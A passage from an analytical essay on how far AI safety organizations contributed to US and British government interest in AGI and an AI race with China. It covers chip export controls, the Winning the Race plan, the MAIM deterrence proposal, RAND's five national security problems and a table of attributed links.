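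This is still only one example, and nothing public shows that the forums gave him the idea. He explained to Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which he could have learned from OpenAI's website. The forums had also covered competition with China, not just catastrophic risk. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) began the session on national security with "innovation and competition with the Chinese government".

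A year later, Congress had not created the program. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But it was meant to use AI for scientific research at the Energy Department's laboratories, not to build AGI.

### What the Biden White House expected

Some senior officials expected AGI. Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, described their thinking in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He disliked the term "AGI", which he defined as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He wasn't sure such a system would arrive within four years, but he expected something close to it, "quite likely" during Trump's presidency. He based this on trends he had followed in the White House.

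Klein said that reaching AGI before China seemed to be the one undisputed priority in AI policy, and asked why it mattered. Buchanan's main example was hacking. He said a country with much better AI could break into more networks and analyze far more of what it stole, and he didn't want China to have that ability if the United States lacked it. He also noted that Biden's order had declared a willingness to work with competitors on safety. Klein complained that people who told him the most important technology in history was two or three years away became vague when he asked what to do about it. Buchanan replied that one could see the trend clearly without a detailed plan for 2027.

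How Buchanan reached these views matters for attribution. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power. He cited a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, and the release of GPT-3 that May. He joined the White House in 2021, and a small group there spent that year and the next preparing controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The government imposed them in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

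Buchanan said the controls didn't depend on any assumption about AGI. Officials justified them by citing the chips' use in nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He had wanted stricter controls and regretted not acting sooner on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. He said the controls gave the United States time, and that it would get no credit for a lead it failed to use.

The chip export controls, the most aggressive American step against China's AI industry, came before the public warnings of 2023, but they did have a connection to AI safety money. Three members of the White House group, Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra, had worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and Khan had studied chip export controls there. Opponents think the controls made a race more likely by treating China as an enemy and separating the two economies. If they are right, the AI safety field's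 largest contribution to a race may have come before it began warning the public.

### How far Washington is racing

Since 2025 the White House has openly made beating China a goal. Its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, proposed fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more exports of American AI. The plan also assigned the government's AI testing center to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, a response to the warnings of 2023, and was renamed in June 2025.

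The United States and China are racing for economic and technological leadership, but less clearly for AGI. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips, in return for a quarter of the revenue. If his government had been convinced that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, it would have had a strong reason to refuse. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, three goals that partly conflict.

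Some experts in Washington also doubted that the United States and China were simply racing to build AGI. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded, brought about 80 people to the Capitol to discuss AGI, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that several participants thought competition among companies was driving the pace of development, with governments mostly reacting. They also thought AGI played a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's. China's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread good-enough AI through existing industries such as manufacturing and health care.

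The participants doubted that a new Manhattan Project would work, because the original relied on secrecy and central control, while private companies do most AI research, much of it in the open. They preferred "no-regrets" steps, such as war games and government testing, which would be useful whenever AGI arrives. The institute paid for the event and helped choose the guests, so the guests' views may not be typical of security officials. But the meeting shows that an AI safety organization could discuss AGI with national security experts in the Capitol without everyone coming away in favor of a race to build it.

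### Deterrence and RAND's five problems

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed a different security policy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for example by cyberattack.

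Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its bid for AI dominance to be sabotaged may decide not to make one. On this reasoning, a crash program like the commission's would be self-defeating, because announcing it would invite an attack. To keep the standoff stable, they wanted states to be open about their AI facilities, agree on how disputes would escalate, and build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

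A reader of the CAIS newsletter passed on an objection from the writer Robert Wright. If AI is advancing as fast as many people expect, he argued, a rational rival should already be sabotaging American projects. The apparent lack of sabotage could mean that rivals don't yet believe in superintelligence, or that they expect to gain more by stealing it. Either would be a problem for deterrence, which requires each side to know and fear what the other is building.

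The paper also shows how far CAIS had moved since its one-sentence statement of 2023, which named no rival country. Deterrence works only if governments already regard superintelligence as a source of great power, so Hendrycks was now trying to manage the results of an attention hazard rather than avoid one. A defense official could adopt the paper's third part, on competitiveness, without the rest. It recommends AI-enhanced weapons and more domestic chipmaking.

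RAND's work was more open-ended. The Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which introduces a talk by Jeff Alstott and three RAND colleagues, calls AGI "plausible" and urges the national security community to take it seriously, but stresses that its arrival and effects are uncertain. The five problems in the RAND paper of that name are a sudden decisive weapon, a broad shift in national power, help for amateurs who want to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and growing instability between states. Because the first two give a government reasons to race and the other three give it reasons to be careful, an official who read all five would have a more balanced picture than the commission offered, though officials may remember only some of them.

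### Which steps lead back to safety organizations

Governments had many reasons to become interested in AGI. ChatGPT made AI famous. OpenAI and its rivals openly said they were trying to build AGI, and technology companies lobbied against regulation by warning about China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, called the timing helpful for people who wanted tighter export controls. Because all these causes pushed governments in the same direction, an organization could have contributed to a decision that would have been made anyway.

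Personal connections and documents narrow this down for some steps more than others:

| Step | Link to AI safety organizations | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Three of the officials had worked at CSET | Chinese military use of chips; the officials' own study of scaling |
| British taskforce, 2023 | Supplied staff, partners and advisers | Sunak's meetings with AI company heads |
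| Reporting rules in Biden's order, 2023 | RAND staff reportedly helped draft them | An administration with few other powers over AI |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored the earlier bill | A committed state senator; public concern |
| Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | Kuiken had helped run the Senate forums | Rivalry with China; the companies' stated aims |
| *Winning the Race*, 2025 | Kept the testing center that grew out of 2023 | Trump's election; company lobbying; DeepSeek |

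The links are strongest where the organizations provided people or wrote legal text, and those steps mostly produced testing, reporting and audits. The links to racing are weaker. Aschenbrenner's essay is the most plausible route from the field to the Manhattan Project proposal, because it drew wide attention in Washington while the commission was still writing its report. But he wrote it for himself rather than for an organization, and nobody has shown that Kuiken relied on it. This difference may partly reflect what gets recorded, because a group will usually say that it helped write a safety law but may never learn that its briefing left an official eager to race.

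Defenders of early engagement can point to the institutions. Buchanan estimated that the Biden administration hired more than a thousand people for AI work across the government in 2023 and 2024. Britain still tests frontier models, and the American testing center outlasted a change of president. Defenders can also argue that if officials were going to learn about AGI anyway, it was better that some of them could measure what a model can do. On this view, even without early engagement, Kuiken or someone like him would have made his proposal, and there would have been no testing center or RAND paper to set against it.

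The other reading is that the warnings taught governments to see AGI as a prize. By 2025 a congressional commission wanted to race for it, Klein could find nobody who disputed the need to beat China, and Trump had discarded the safety rules before any other part of the earlier policy. Testing and racing can also reinforce each other. A government that tests models' hacking ability learns how useful they would be to its own spies, as GCHQ presumably has. The Szilárd case shows that scientists can regret what their warnings set in motion, even when the government would probably have learned of the weapon eventually.

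More documents support the first reading, though the second would have the worse outcome if true. On the evidence so far, safety organizations played a real part in building the government's capacity to test AI and probably a small part in making it want to win. The second estimate is much less certain because it depends on what Kuiken and his colleagues had read and whom they had talked to before the commission finished its research in October 2024, and they have said very little about that in public.
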